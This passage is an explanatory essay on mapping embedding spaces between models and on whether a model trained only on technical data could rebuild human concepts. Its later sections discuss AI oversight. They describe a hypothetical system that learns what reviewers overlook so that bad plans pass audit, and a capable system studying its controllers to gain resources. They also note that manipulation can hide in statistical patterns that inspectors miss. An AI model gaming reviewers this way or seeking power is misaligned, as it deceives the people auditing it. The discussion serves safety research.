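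VecMap's results vary between tests, however. Patra and colleagues got 0.0% with it in both directions between English and Chinese, where the adversarial method got over 30%, and it also failed on many of the language pairs that Vulić and colleagues tried. The failed match between UN documents and web pages also used VecMap.

Better methods have largely overcome differences in training algorithms. The relaxed start from Grave and colleagues aligned English models trained with different algorithms, and Dar's cluster matching aligned text-embedding models built on different pretrained networks. Good maps existed in both cases, and the difficulty was finding them.

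For the same reason, alignment only partly works for distant languages. A better solver can reach the 28% that identical words gave for Finnish, but it can't find structure that the two spaces don't share.

Domain mismatch has been the hardest cause of failure to fix. Vec2vec lost accuracy on medical records, which suggests that newer methods are also sensitive to subject matter, although in that case the subject changed between training and testing rather than between the two sides. Among word-vector methods, Ali and colleagues recovered the most accuracy, using 5,000 known pairs to retrain the foreign vectors to fit the English ones. The table gives accuracy when the foreign text was news and the English text was either news or web pages.

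| Language | Ordinary vectors, news | Ordinary vectors, web | Retrained vectors, news | Retrained vectors, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.1% | 9.7% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Ukrainian | 13.9% | 10.2% | 28.0% | 26.5% |
| Tamil | 10.8% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

The retrained vectors lost very little from the mismatch, but the mismatch was mild, and the web condition had over 30 times as much English text, which may have hidden some of the harm. The published algorithm groups related words using the English side of the test dictionary as well as the training dictionary, so the scores may be too high. The method also needs 5,000 pairs, so it doesn't help when there are none.

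### Leaving items unmatched

Most of the solvers assume that every item has a counterpart. When the subjects differ, many items don't, and pairing them anyway can cause the solver to mismatch items that do. For instance, suppose that in the four-item example an unrelated item v replaces x, the counterpart of d, in space B. Its similarities are 0.60 to y, 0.90 to w and 0.40 to z.

If all four items must have partners, the matching with the lowest error (0.3575) is a–v, b–w, c–y, d–z, in which only b is matched correctly. The matching that keeps the three true pairs and pairs d with v has an error of 0.6175, so a perfect solver would not return it.

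If the solver may leave out one item on each side, the best answer is a–y, b–w, c–z, with an error of 0.0075. All three pairs are right, but the margin is small, since replacing a–y with a–v raises the error only to 0.0125.

The solver also needs a penalty for each pair it omits, to keep it from omitting too many. With only two pairs, it could match a and b to v and w. The similarity between a and b is exactly 0.90, as is the similarity between v and w, so the error would be 0 even though at least one pair would be wrong. Here, any penalty between 0.0075 and 0.35 produces the three correct pairs, while a smaller one leaves two pairs and a larger one forces all four. Someone who doesn't know the correct pairs has to choose the penalty without knowing how many items have counterparts.

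Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein matching applies this idea to couplings. Séjourné and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and *One Size does not Fit All* (2026) explains that the standard form causes problems when spaces have different sizes or contain outliers, because it has to match all the weight on both sides. In simplified form, the unbalanced version minimises

Σ (Cᵢₖ − C′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ + ε₁ D(Γ₁, μ) + ε₂ D(Γ₂, ν)

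The first term is the usual disagreement between similarities or distances under the coupling Γ. The items on the two sides have original weights μ and ν, while Γ₁ and Γ₂ are the weights the coupling uses. D measures how much the used weights differ from the original ones, so ε₁ and ε₂ set the penalty for leaving weight unmatched. Very large values recover the standard method. If both are zero, matching nothing minimizes the objective.

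*Robust Alignment via Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2025) handles contaminated data by computing the distance on only part of each dataset. In *Joint Metric Space Embedding by Unbalanced OT with Gromov-Wasserstein Marginal Penalization* (2025), Beier, Piening and colleagues place two different kinds of data in a common space without known correspondences. They prove that their objective always has a best solution, but the solver works on a relaxed version of the problem.

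Partial matching can leave out a word with no counterpart, such as a drug name that never occurs in parliamentary text, but it doesn't solve the problem of words that occur on both sides with different neighbours. *Resolution* might appear near *vote* and *amendment* in parliamentary text and near *symptoms* and *treatment* in medical text. Leaving out such a word loses a true pair, but keeping it adds misleading similarities. None of the word-vector experiments on mismatched subjects described here used partial matching, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy partial matching could recover.

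## Mapping a technical model onto human concepts from outside

The solvers that failed on mismatched texts had only two finished sets of vectors. An outsider inspecting a technical model would usually have the model itself and could run it on any input. Each input that both the technical model and an ordinary language model can process gives a known pair of vectors. For example, the outsider can give both models the sentence "the beaker holds 200 millilitres of water", record the two vectors, and repeat this for thousands of other sentences. They can then use the Procrustes formula to compute a map from these pairs, without adversarial training or Gromov-Wasserstein matching.

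Aligning by structure alone matters only for concepts that no technical input expresses, such as grief. The outsider can type "grief" into the technical model and get a vector back, but if the word never appeared in the training data, the vector reflects little more than its spelling.

### Shared, partly shared and absent concepts

What kind of match is possible depends on how much of a concept appears in technical data.

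| Group | Examples | What the technical data contain | Possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | quantity, cause, container | Most of the concept | A map fitted to pairs and tested on other pairs |
| Partly shared | tool, error, cost | One sense of it | Pairs for the technical sense only |
| Absent | grief, promise | Traces at most | Structure alone, or no match |

Containers are easy to map, because a flask holds a liquid and a list in a program holds items much as a box holds shoes. *Cost* is harder, because in technical text it is usually a number that an algorithm minimises, while in ordinary text it can also be what someone gives up, as in "the war cost him his brother". A general model's average vector for "cost" mixes the two senses, so the outsider should pair vectors for whole sentences that use the technical sense. Even then, a reader who sees only the label "cost" could think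 that the technical model represents sacrifice, so the outsider should specify in the label which sense the pairs support.

Shared spelling can also mislead. In JavaScript, a promise is an object that stands for a result that hasn't arrived yet. A technical model's training data would use the word constantly in this sense, but never for a commitment made to a friend.

A map fitted to shared concepts can be applied to any vector, so it will also assign grief a place in the technical space. How far to trust that place depends on which directions the pairs cover. Suppose all the paired concepts in a two-dimensional space lie along the first axis, and grief is at (0.6, 0.8). An orthogonal map that keeps (1, 0) fixed can either leave the second coordinate alone or flip its sign, so grief lands at (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8). The cosine between these two places is −0.28. Adding more pairs along the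 first axis wouldn't determine which is right.

Structure could in principle identify a technical model's counterpart to grief, because grief has its own pattern of similarities to loss, funerals and consolation. But those concepts, like grief, are mostly absent from the technical data, so grief may have no counterpart in the model.

### Scientific models agree with one another

The broadest evidence on models with restricted training comes from the sciences. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, mostly of molecules, materials and proteins. Nine of the 59 entries are for three general language models and one is a random baseline, which leaves 49 for scientific models. Many entries are versions of the same architectures. Some of the scientific models read a molecule as a SMILES string,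 which writes its atoms and bonds as a line of text. Others take the three-dimensional coordinates of the atoms, and the protein models take amino-acid sequences or folded structures.

The researchers gave the models the same structures, typically 50,000 from a dataset, and compared the resulting vectors in four ways:

- Centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are near neighbours in both models. They mostly used the 25 nearest neighbours.
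- Distance correlation compares all the distances in one model with all those in the other.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates the smallest number of variables that could describe a model's vectors.
- Information imbalance takes each item's nearest neighbour in one model and finds how highly it ranks in the other. The result can differ by direction, which shows when one model's vectors contain information that the other's lack.

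On small molecules, models that take strings as input had representations similar to those of models that take coordinates, though less similar than those of models with the same kind of input. Their CKNNA scores were still higher than the best that earlier work had found between language and vision models. Protein sequence and structure models scored nearly twice as high as the best string and coordinate models did on small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The intrinsic dimensions of the representations were also similar across models, at about 5 for the small molecules and 10 for the most varied set of materials.

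These conditions favour agreement. The small molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string contained most of the information in the coordinates. This is close to the idealised world Huh and colleagues described, where observations are one-to-one.

On large molecules unlike anything in their training data, materials models predicted energies poorly, and their local agreement fell. But they agreed more by distance correlation and information imbalance, because nearly all of them had collapsed onto similar vectors that left out important chemical information. Models with the same training data resembled each other most on familiar materials, but on the unfamiliar molecules the closest resemblance was between models with the same architecture. High agreement can therefore mean that models are failing in the same way, and an outsider should suspect this first if two technical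 models give similar vectors for "grief".

The three language models are the closest to a direct test of matching a technical model with a general one. Given SMILES strings, they agreed strongly with string-based chemistry models, and agreed with coordinate-based models about as well as the string-based chemistry models did. Given the same molecules as lists of atomic coordinates, they produced vectors that were close to noise. In one example, Qwen3 treated the chemical formula in its input as a badly written SMILES string. So a general model and a chemistry model can share structure, but only for inputs that both can interpret.

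Edamadaka and colleagues think the scientific models are learning a common representation of physical reality. Even if they are, we could infer little about human concepts from that. Two chemistry models could agree perfectly on which molecules resemble ethanol without having anything that corresponds to drunkenness or a wedding toast. The researchers also gave every model the same molecules, so they did not test whether a solver could recover the pairs.

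### Human concepts in a chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether human chess concepts could be found in this network.

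They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 if not. More complicated functions, such as how safe the king is, came from the scoring rules of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The researchers also wrote 116 functions of their own. For each concept and layer, they then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value c from the layer's activations z:

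c ≈ w · z + b

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A layer has 16,384 activations, so without this penalty a probe could fit chance patterns in the data. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and scored them on other positions using r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

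The probes recovered many concepts. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² was very low near the start of training, but after 64,000 steps it was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results.

Two controls make these results more convincing. The first fitted probes directly to the board, because if a probe can read a concept such as piece count from the input, finding that concept in the network isn't evidence that the network computed it. The second trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that they couldn't fit arbitrary targets.

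Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never appeared. The probe may have missed them because there are usually many pawns on the board, and information spread over many squares needs many weights, which the penalty discourages. Other concepts, such as threats, were easiest to recover from early layers and harder to recover from later ones. An outsider who examines only the last layer, as is common, could wrongly conclude that such concepts are missing.

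Errors can be informative too. The probe favoured White too much in 12 of the positions where its prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately, so the two programs divide the work between scoring and search differently. An outsider who found a partial match between a technical concept and a human one could look for a similar pattern in the mismatches.

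A successful probe doesn't prove that the network represents the concept, since the probe may be using something that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that testing on new positions doesn't rule this out. It is also difficult to change one concept at a time in chess, because changing whether a queen can be captured usually changes much else on the board.

The study is good evidence that training a technical model on a restricted subject can produce human concepts about that subject. It isn't evidence of matching by structure, because every probe used labels for positions that both people and the network could evaluate. The study also tested only concepts about chess positions. It didn't look for a counterpart to an opponent's nerves or pride, which self-play would be unlikely to produce in AlphaZero.

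### Concepts without a human name

The match can also fail because the machine has concepts that people lack. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero.

Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with lines that it rates lower. For each comparison, they look for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

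v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the better and worse lines. The idea is that v represents something that the better line increases. If the better line instead avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed two filters. The first kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in positions that exemplified it after training on other such positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if it was easier to reconstruct from directions common in AlphaZero's own games than from directions common in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

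Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop, leaving the black king more exposed. The grandmaster developed the bishop directly to its final square and missed the provocation. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for that concept but two of the next four.

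The study is encouraging but small. Each player attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the improvements were one to five puzzles. Puzzle difficulty may also have varied, and practice could explain some of the gain. Even if the players learned something, it may not have been exactly what the vector represents.

The outsider could use a similar approach to interpret an unfamiliar representation in a technical model, by finding the inputs that activate it most and showing them to a specialist. This works only if the specialist understands the inputs. Schut and colleagues also found that about ten labeled examples were often enough to find a good vector for a simple known concept, such as which chess pieces are on the board.

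### How far a few pairs go

Mapping one whole model onto another takes more pairs than mapping a single concept. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) measured how many by matching a vision model with a language model. The method first fits a linear map to the known image-text pairs, then trains a more accurate map on those pairs and a large collection of unpaired images and texts. During this second step, it uses optimal transport to keep the matches among the unpaired items close to those the first map produces.

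The table shows how often the top result was correct when the researchers searched for photographs by caption or captions by photograph. The supervised method, SAIL, uses only pairs.

| Method and training data | Caption to photograph | Photograph to caption |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL, 10,000 pairs | 21.0% | 27.4% |
| SOTAlign, 10,000 pairs and a million unpaired images and texts | 26.5% | 34.1% |
| SAIL, a million pairs | 35.5% | 45.5% |

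Overall, SOTAlign needed about a quarter as many pairs as SAIL to reach the same accuracy. But both methods failed with only 100 pairs, even when SOTAlign had a million unpaired items on each side.

The unpaired data helped only if it was relevant. Replacing it with random vectors left accuracy close to SAIL's. Replacing the unpaired captions with Wikipedia text removed nearly all of the gain in these searches, which fits the earlier results on domain mismatch. The method tolerated wrong pairs better than irrelevant unpaired data. Shuffling half of the first stage's pairs lowered average accuracy from 30.8% to 26.6%, still above SAIL's 23.6%.

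The number of pairs needed depends on what the two models have in common. In a test that matched recorded speech with its text, a simple linear method with 1,000 pairs identified 72–75% of about 2,600 items, and SOTAlign raised this to 78–83%. A recording and its transcript contain the same words, while a photograph and its caption may share only a few details. Two models given the same technical sentences are probably closer to the speech case. The outsider could check this in advance with the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which correlated at 0.95 with SOTAlign's accuracy across pairs of vision and language models.

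*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Kim and Yue, 2026) also starts from frozen vision and language models, but trains an autoencoder for each to align their representations. This suits someone who wants a working combined system, but it is risky for inspecting a technical model because the autoencoders might learn distinctions that the model doesn't make. A simple linear map is safer for inspection, even if it's less accurate.

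The outsider can produce 10,000 pairs in an afternoon by running both models on 10,000 technical sentences. But because the sentences are all technical, the pairs could determine the map very precisely for quantity and cause and still leave it undetermined for grief.

### A direct test

None of these studies trained a model on technical text alone and scored how well human concepts of each group could be matched to it. An experiment could do so as follows:

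1. Train a technical model on mathematics, code, physics and chemistry, after filtering out text about people. Train a second version on the same data with the comments removed from the code and the names of variables replaced by arbitrary codes. Train two general models of the same size on separate collections of ordinary text.
2. Choose several hundred concepts and sort them into shared, partly shared and absent before computing any vectors. Use word counts from the filtered data, along with judges who won't see the results.
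3. Represent each shared concept by an average over many sentences, with different sentences for each model. If both models read the same sentences, even an untrained network could match them by their words.
4. For absent concepts, write descriptions in technical vocabulary. For *promise*, one could be "Agent A reports that it will perform an action later, and agent B changes its plan because of the report." Do the same for the everyday senses of partly shared concepts.
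5. Fit an orthogonal map and a general linear map to most of the shared concepts. Keep back the rest of that group, and all of the other two.
6. Repeat the match without any pairs, using a solver that may leave items unmatched. Choose its penalty for unmatched items on a different pair of models.
7. Run the whole procedure again with shuffled pairs, with an untrained network in place of the technical model, and with simple word counts in place of its vectors. Match the two general models to each other to see what a good score looks like.
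8. Report accuracy separately for each group, and for the technical and everyday senses of partly shared concepts. Include close rivals among the candidates, such as *threat* and *prediction* for *promise*.

With 100 test concepts and 100 candidates, random guessing gets one right on average and five or more about once in 300 attempts. The descriptions in step 4 are the weakest part of the design, because whoever writes them already understands promises and may put the answer into the wording. Accuracy on absent concepts is therefore evidence about the technical model only if it clearly beats the word counts and the untrained network as well as chance.

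In the run without pairs, absent concepts should instead be scored by how often the solver leaves them unmatched, since the technical model may have nothing to match them to. If the solver matches grief as often as quantity, its matches can't show whether a concept is present in the model.

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Shared concepts match well, and absent ones do no better than the baselines | Shared structure comes from shared subject matter, so a map would cover technical concepts only |
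| Absent concepts beat the baselines, but only when comments and names remain | Traces of people in technical data provide the link |
| Absent concepts beat the baselines even without comments and names | Models converge on structure well beyond the subjects they trained on |
| Shared concepts match with pairs but not without them | A map exists, but structure alone isn't enough for the solver to find it |
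| Shared concepts fail even with pairs, while the two general models match each other | Technical training produces different concepts even for technical subjects |

The third result would need the most scrutiny, because people wrote the programs for human purposes, and traces of those purposes remain after comments and names are removed. Repeating the test on data that no person wrote, such as simulated physics or automatically generated proofs, would help separate convergence from the effect of these traces.

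## Whether a technical model could make the connection itself

Leaving information about people out of a technical model's training protects them only as long as the model can't reconstruct that information. The model would have to do this without the labelled space that an outsider has.

### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean what a system learns about people from their behaviour, stated preferences or approval. Their main argument is that a human model can make audits of the system less independent. Suppose a powerful AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and the plans look sensible and come with supporting evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust those plans more if the system had no human model. A system with one may have learned what looks good to reviewers, who would then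 be checking its work with the same judgement it has learned to satisfy.

In a hypothetical example, two systems each produce 60 good plans and 40 bad ones, and reviewers approve every good plan. The first system knows nothing about the reviewers, so only four of its bad plans pass, by accident, and about 94% of its 64 approved plans are good. The second has learned what reviewers overlook, so 36 of its bad plans pass and only 62.5% of its approved plans are good, although it is no worse at designing networks.

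Testing can weaken this independence even if the system has no model of humans. If developers keep rejecting and repairing a system until its plans pass, they may end up selecting one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but expect the selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only when developers move from one version to the next, not throughout the system's own search for a good answer.

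They also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's goal, a goal about puzzles is safer than one about what people want. In a small accident of this kind at OpenAI, a coding mistake reversed a language model's reward. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that.

Garrabrant later emphasised a different reason, which is that overseers may find it easier to confirm that a system isn't thinking about people at all than that its thoughts about people are harmless. This would make the technical model a good candidate for outside inspection, provided the inspector could recognise thoughts about people in its representations.

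### Why a useful system may need a human model

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that avoiding human models sacrifices too much performance. He treats each bit of information about what people want as halving the huge range of things a system could do. A general rule such as "prefer plans with few side effects" supplies relatively few bits. He argues that a system with enough bits to be useful, and that interprets them correctly, already understands people well.

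Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They grant that the transit problem is difficult even to state without referring to the people who will ride the trains, and that a superhuman theorem prover wouldn't obviously lead to a better future on its own. They present their arguments as reasons for more research, not as decisive.

Shah accepted that some scientific work, such as AlphaFold's prediction of protein structures, needs little knowledge of people. But he doubted that anyone could train a system to reason well about science in general with so little knowledge of people, because it is much easier for a system to learn reasoning from humans. He thought the approach would matter mainly if developers could accept worse performance, either because the whole world coordinated or because one developer was far ahead. His point about competition seems right, but it doesn't make the audit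 argument wrong.

His other objection applies more directly to the technical model. Ignorance of people might keep a slightly superhuman system safe, but a much more capable system with its own goals might want more resources, and would then have a reason to study the people who control those resources. How quickly it could learn about them depends on what material it has access to.

| What reaches the model | The task it faces | What it would need |
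|---|---|---|
| No human material | Inference, with no second set to align | Traces of people in its data or surroundings |
| Unlabelled human text, after training | Unsupervised translation, with its own knowledge as the prior | Many relations that hold in both the text and its technical knowledge |
| Conversation and feedback | Alignment with anchors | Enough varied feedback to separate similar concepts |

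### With no human material

A model trained only on technical data could still infer things about the people who produced it. Music software commonly stores 44,100 samples of sound per second, enough to reproduce frequencies up to 22,050 Hz, so its users probably can't hear much above that. Image files usually describe a colour with three numbers, which hints that human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. The times at which programmers save their work would show daily and weekly rhythms.

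Code can also reveal more sensitive facts about people. Password resets suggest that users forget, refund procedures suggest that they change their minds, and security software describes how they trick one another. Security code is therefore a greater concern than physics papers for anyone trying to keep a system from learning about deception.

Removing these traces would require data that no person wrote. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world generated automatically by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Such a system might still reason that something built its world, but too many possible builders would fit what it knows. For example, it couldn't tell from simulated physics whether its builders bury their dead.

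### What natural latents guarantee

There is a mathematical reason to expect a technical model and a person to share some concepts without communicating. A latent is a variable that a model doesn't observe but uses to explain its observations, such as a coin's bias when the observations are flips. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related.

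Alice has this guarantee exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

- Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is close to being one for two well-separated portions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. We can estimate the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the detailed state of the other.

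As an exact example, suppose two cameras film the same traffic light, which is either red or green. The first camera also films a coin toss, and the second films a different coin toss. Alice's latent is the colour of the light. Either recording shows the colour, and once we know it, the recordings have nothing else in common. Bob's latent might be the colour together with the first coin toss. It contains more than he needs, but Alice's latent is still a function of it. Bob couldn't leave out the colour, because his latent then wouldn't explain why both recordings show the same one.

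The general proof follows the same reasoning. Bob's latent has to account for everything X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's latent is something they share, so Bob's determines hers. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent. Either choice trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent has to be a function of each.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the theorem for conditions that hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually gives the same answer, so redundancy nearly holds. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

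The theorem guarantees a translation only where a natural latent exists, and many pairs of observations have none. It also doesn't provide a way to find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents.

The theorem also doesn't cover anything that only one agent has observed. Suppose Alice has attended funerals and Bob has seen only simulated gases. There is no pair of observations about funerals to which both assign the same probabilities, so the theorem's premise fails. This doesn't establish whether Bob has a concept of grief. For a technical model, the theorem supports shared concepts such as temperature, but it doesn't apply to concepts absent from the model's data, such as grief.

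### After reading human text

Human text changes this because both the model and people can observe it. Suppose a widow writes two letters, and her grief is clear in each. Any latent that explains everything the two letters share must contain whatever a reader can tell from either letter alone. So if a model predicted such letters as people would, and explained what they had in common, it would have to contain the information that she was grieving. That information might be scattered across the model, and the theorem doesn't provide a label for it.

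A model that hasn't yet learned to predict human text would first have to translate it, using its own knowledge as the prior for choosing between translations. For example, it might read in an unknown language that *blick* norps when it gets hot, that norping fills the kitchen with blick, and that cold blick turns hard. Its knowledge of physics would favour "water" over "iron" for *blick* and "boil" for *norp*, since iron doesn't boil at ordinary kitchen temperatures.

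Knowledge of physics would help much less with a sentence such as "she forgave her brother". Forgiving him, resenting him and forgetting him are all physically possible, so the prior barely distinguishes those readings. If the model had no counterpart for forgiveness, it would have to learn the concept from the text, as an ordinary language model does.

Unlike the octopus on the cable, the model would start with some knowledge of the world. After matching words for time, cause and action, it could use them to work out what a promise is, much as Lewis's detective could introduce Jack the Ripper by description. This requires text in which the unfamiliar words have many links to the familiar ones.

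In practice, the task would probably be easier still. Technical papers and novels in English share words such as *before*, *heat*, *because* and *break*, which act as anchors even though their senses sometimes differ. A technical model trained on English would therefore not have to interpret novels from structure alone.

### What bilingual models do with unpaired text

The nearest evidence comes from language models that learned two human languages from unpaired text. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained each network to predict hidden words in English and one other language (French, Russian or Chinese). They then trained each network on a task using only English examples and tested it in the other language. Success would mean the network had connected the two languages well enough to apply what it learned in one to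 the other.

The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), finding names and analysing grammar. The table gives the standard model's average score on each task, then the change in points when the researchers altered one part of the setup. The networks had eight layers.

| Version | Inference | Names | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 70.2 | 68.1 | 52.9 |
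| Other language from web pages instead of Wikipedia | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| No shared vocabulary | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Extra anchors from a dictionary | +1.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Separate first three layers | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Separate first six layers | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |

The researchers removed the shared vocabulary by marking every word with its language, so even *DNA* and *Paris* each became two unrelated symbols. The networks still connected the languages almost as well. Wu and colleagues mention concurrent work by Karthikeyan K and colleagues that also found identical words played only a minor role.

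Shared layers mattered far more. When each language had its own word vectors and its own first six layers, accuracy on the inference task fell to 35.8% for Russian and 34.4% for Chinese, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network saves capacity by representing similar meanings in the same way, and that the languages' similar structure makes this possible. The results fit that explanation but don't test it directly.

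If it is right, training a technical model further on human text would somewhat favor reusing the concepts the model already had. But Wu and colleagues trained on both languages together from the start. A model that learned physics first might instead form a separate set of concepts for novels, or overwrite some of the old ones.

The small loss from using web pages is also surprising, given how badly differences in subject matter hurt word-vector matching. But web pages and Wikipedia differ fairly mildly in subject matter. Both describe people, places and events, and neither resembles a collection of chemistry papers with all mention of chemists removed.

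Separately trained models can also develop similar structure. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, each trained on a single language. They gave the models the same sentences in translation and measured agreement with CKA, which compares the models' whole tables of similarities between sentences. Across the 36 pairs of languages, CKA averaged 0.78 for true translations on one collection of sentences and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Agreement rose with the amount of training text and was higher for related languages. It was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

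Agreement on individual words was only 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. Whole situations may be easier to match than single concepts, although CKA values from different kinds of representation aren't strictly comparable.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one model could use another's representations. They used translated sentences to fit a rotation between an English model and a German one, copied a rotated internal state from the English model into the German model, and prompted the German model to complete a sentence about a capital city. They report that its answer changed to the English model's in most cases, though one of their measures counts any increase in the probability of that answer as a success. This is better evidence of shared content than a similarity score, because the German model has to use the transferred state to produce its answer.

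The experiment shows that the same rotation works on a new task, but finding that rotation required paired sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that either model could find the other's concepts by itself. All the models in these two studies also learned from ordinary human writing, which describes families, illnesses and quarrels in every language. The evidence therefore applies fairly well to concepts that technical and ordinary texts share, but hardly at all to concepts that appear in only one of them.

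### A few examples, then feedback

A model that interacts with people has a much easier task, because each correction can supply an anchor. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much a few anchors help language models trained only on text. They used a grid of text characters to show a model what "left" meant, then tested it on related words not in the examples, such as "right". They ran similar tests with colours. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, learned the words in the examples and generalised to several others.

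These few examples were presumably enough because the model had already learned how the words relate to one another. If "left" and "right" are opposites, an example of one provides a good deal of information about the other. A technical model would have learned the same relations between directions from geometry, so the result might well carry over to direction words. It wouldn't have learned how shame relates to embarrassment, so one example of shame would leave many possibilities open.

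Approval alone can act as only a weak anchor, because each yes or no supplies at most one bit. A model that knew nothing about how 500 words related to 500 concepts would need at least about 3,800 yes-or-no answers to match them. Any structure the two sets shared would reduce that number. A spoken correction such as "don't tell her yet, she'd be hurt" supplies much more information, since it links a situation, an action and a reaction.

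Feedback can also give the model concepts it lacked. A model that repeatedly announced one action and then did another would receive complaints, and could learn from them what a promise is, even if it previously had no corresponding concept.

Developers who want to keep human knowledge out therefore have to consider both what the model reads and how they judge its work. A program can check a proof, and a test rig can measure whether a circuit works, without telling the model much about people. A person who rates the model's reasoning step by step reveals what they find convincing. Shah and Garrabrant agreed on this point in a 2021 discussion of human models. Shah guessed that such ratings might multiply the human information in a physics system's training by ten, a number he said he had made up, but would add almost nothing for a system that already worked in sales. Rating the reasoning gives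 developers more control over how the system thinks but makes the audit somewhat less independent.

### Relating concepts and predicting people

A model could match every human concept correctly and still be poor at predicting people. It might place *grief* near *loss* and *funeral* but be unable to predict whether a particular mourner would want company. A model can also predict some behaviour without any human concepts. For example, one that forecasts electricity demand may predict a jump at six in the evening without containing anything that corresponds to coming home or cooking dinner.

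Manipulation depends mostly on prediction. The transit system in the audit example needs to predict which plans reviewers will approve, and a statistical pattern such as "long reports pass more often" may be enough. The system doesn't need to represent the fact that reviewers are tired, or have a concept of tiredness. An inspector who looked only for representations of human concepts could miss such a pattern.

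A direct test would have the technical model predict which report in each pair a group of reviewers approved. Its score should be compared with those of a general model and a simple rule, such as always picking the longer report. Repeating the test after giving the model ten novels, then a thousand, and then a few hundred ratings would show how quickly it learned to predict the reviewers' choices. Neither the bilingual models nor the natural-latent theorem can establish that rate.
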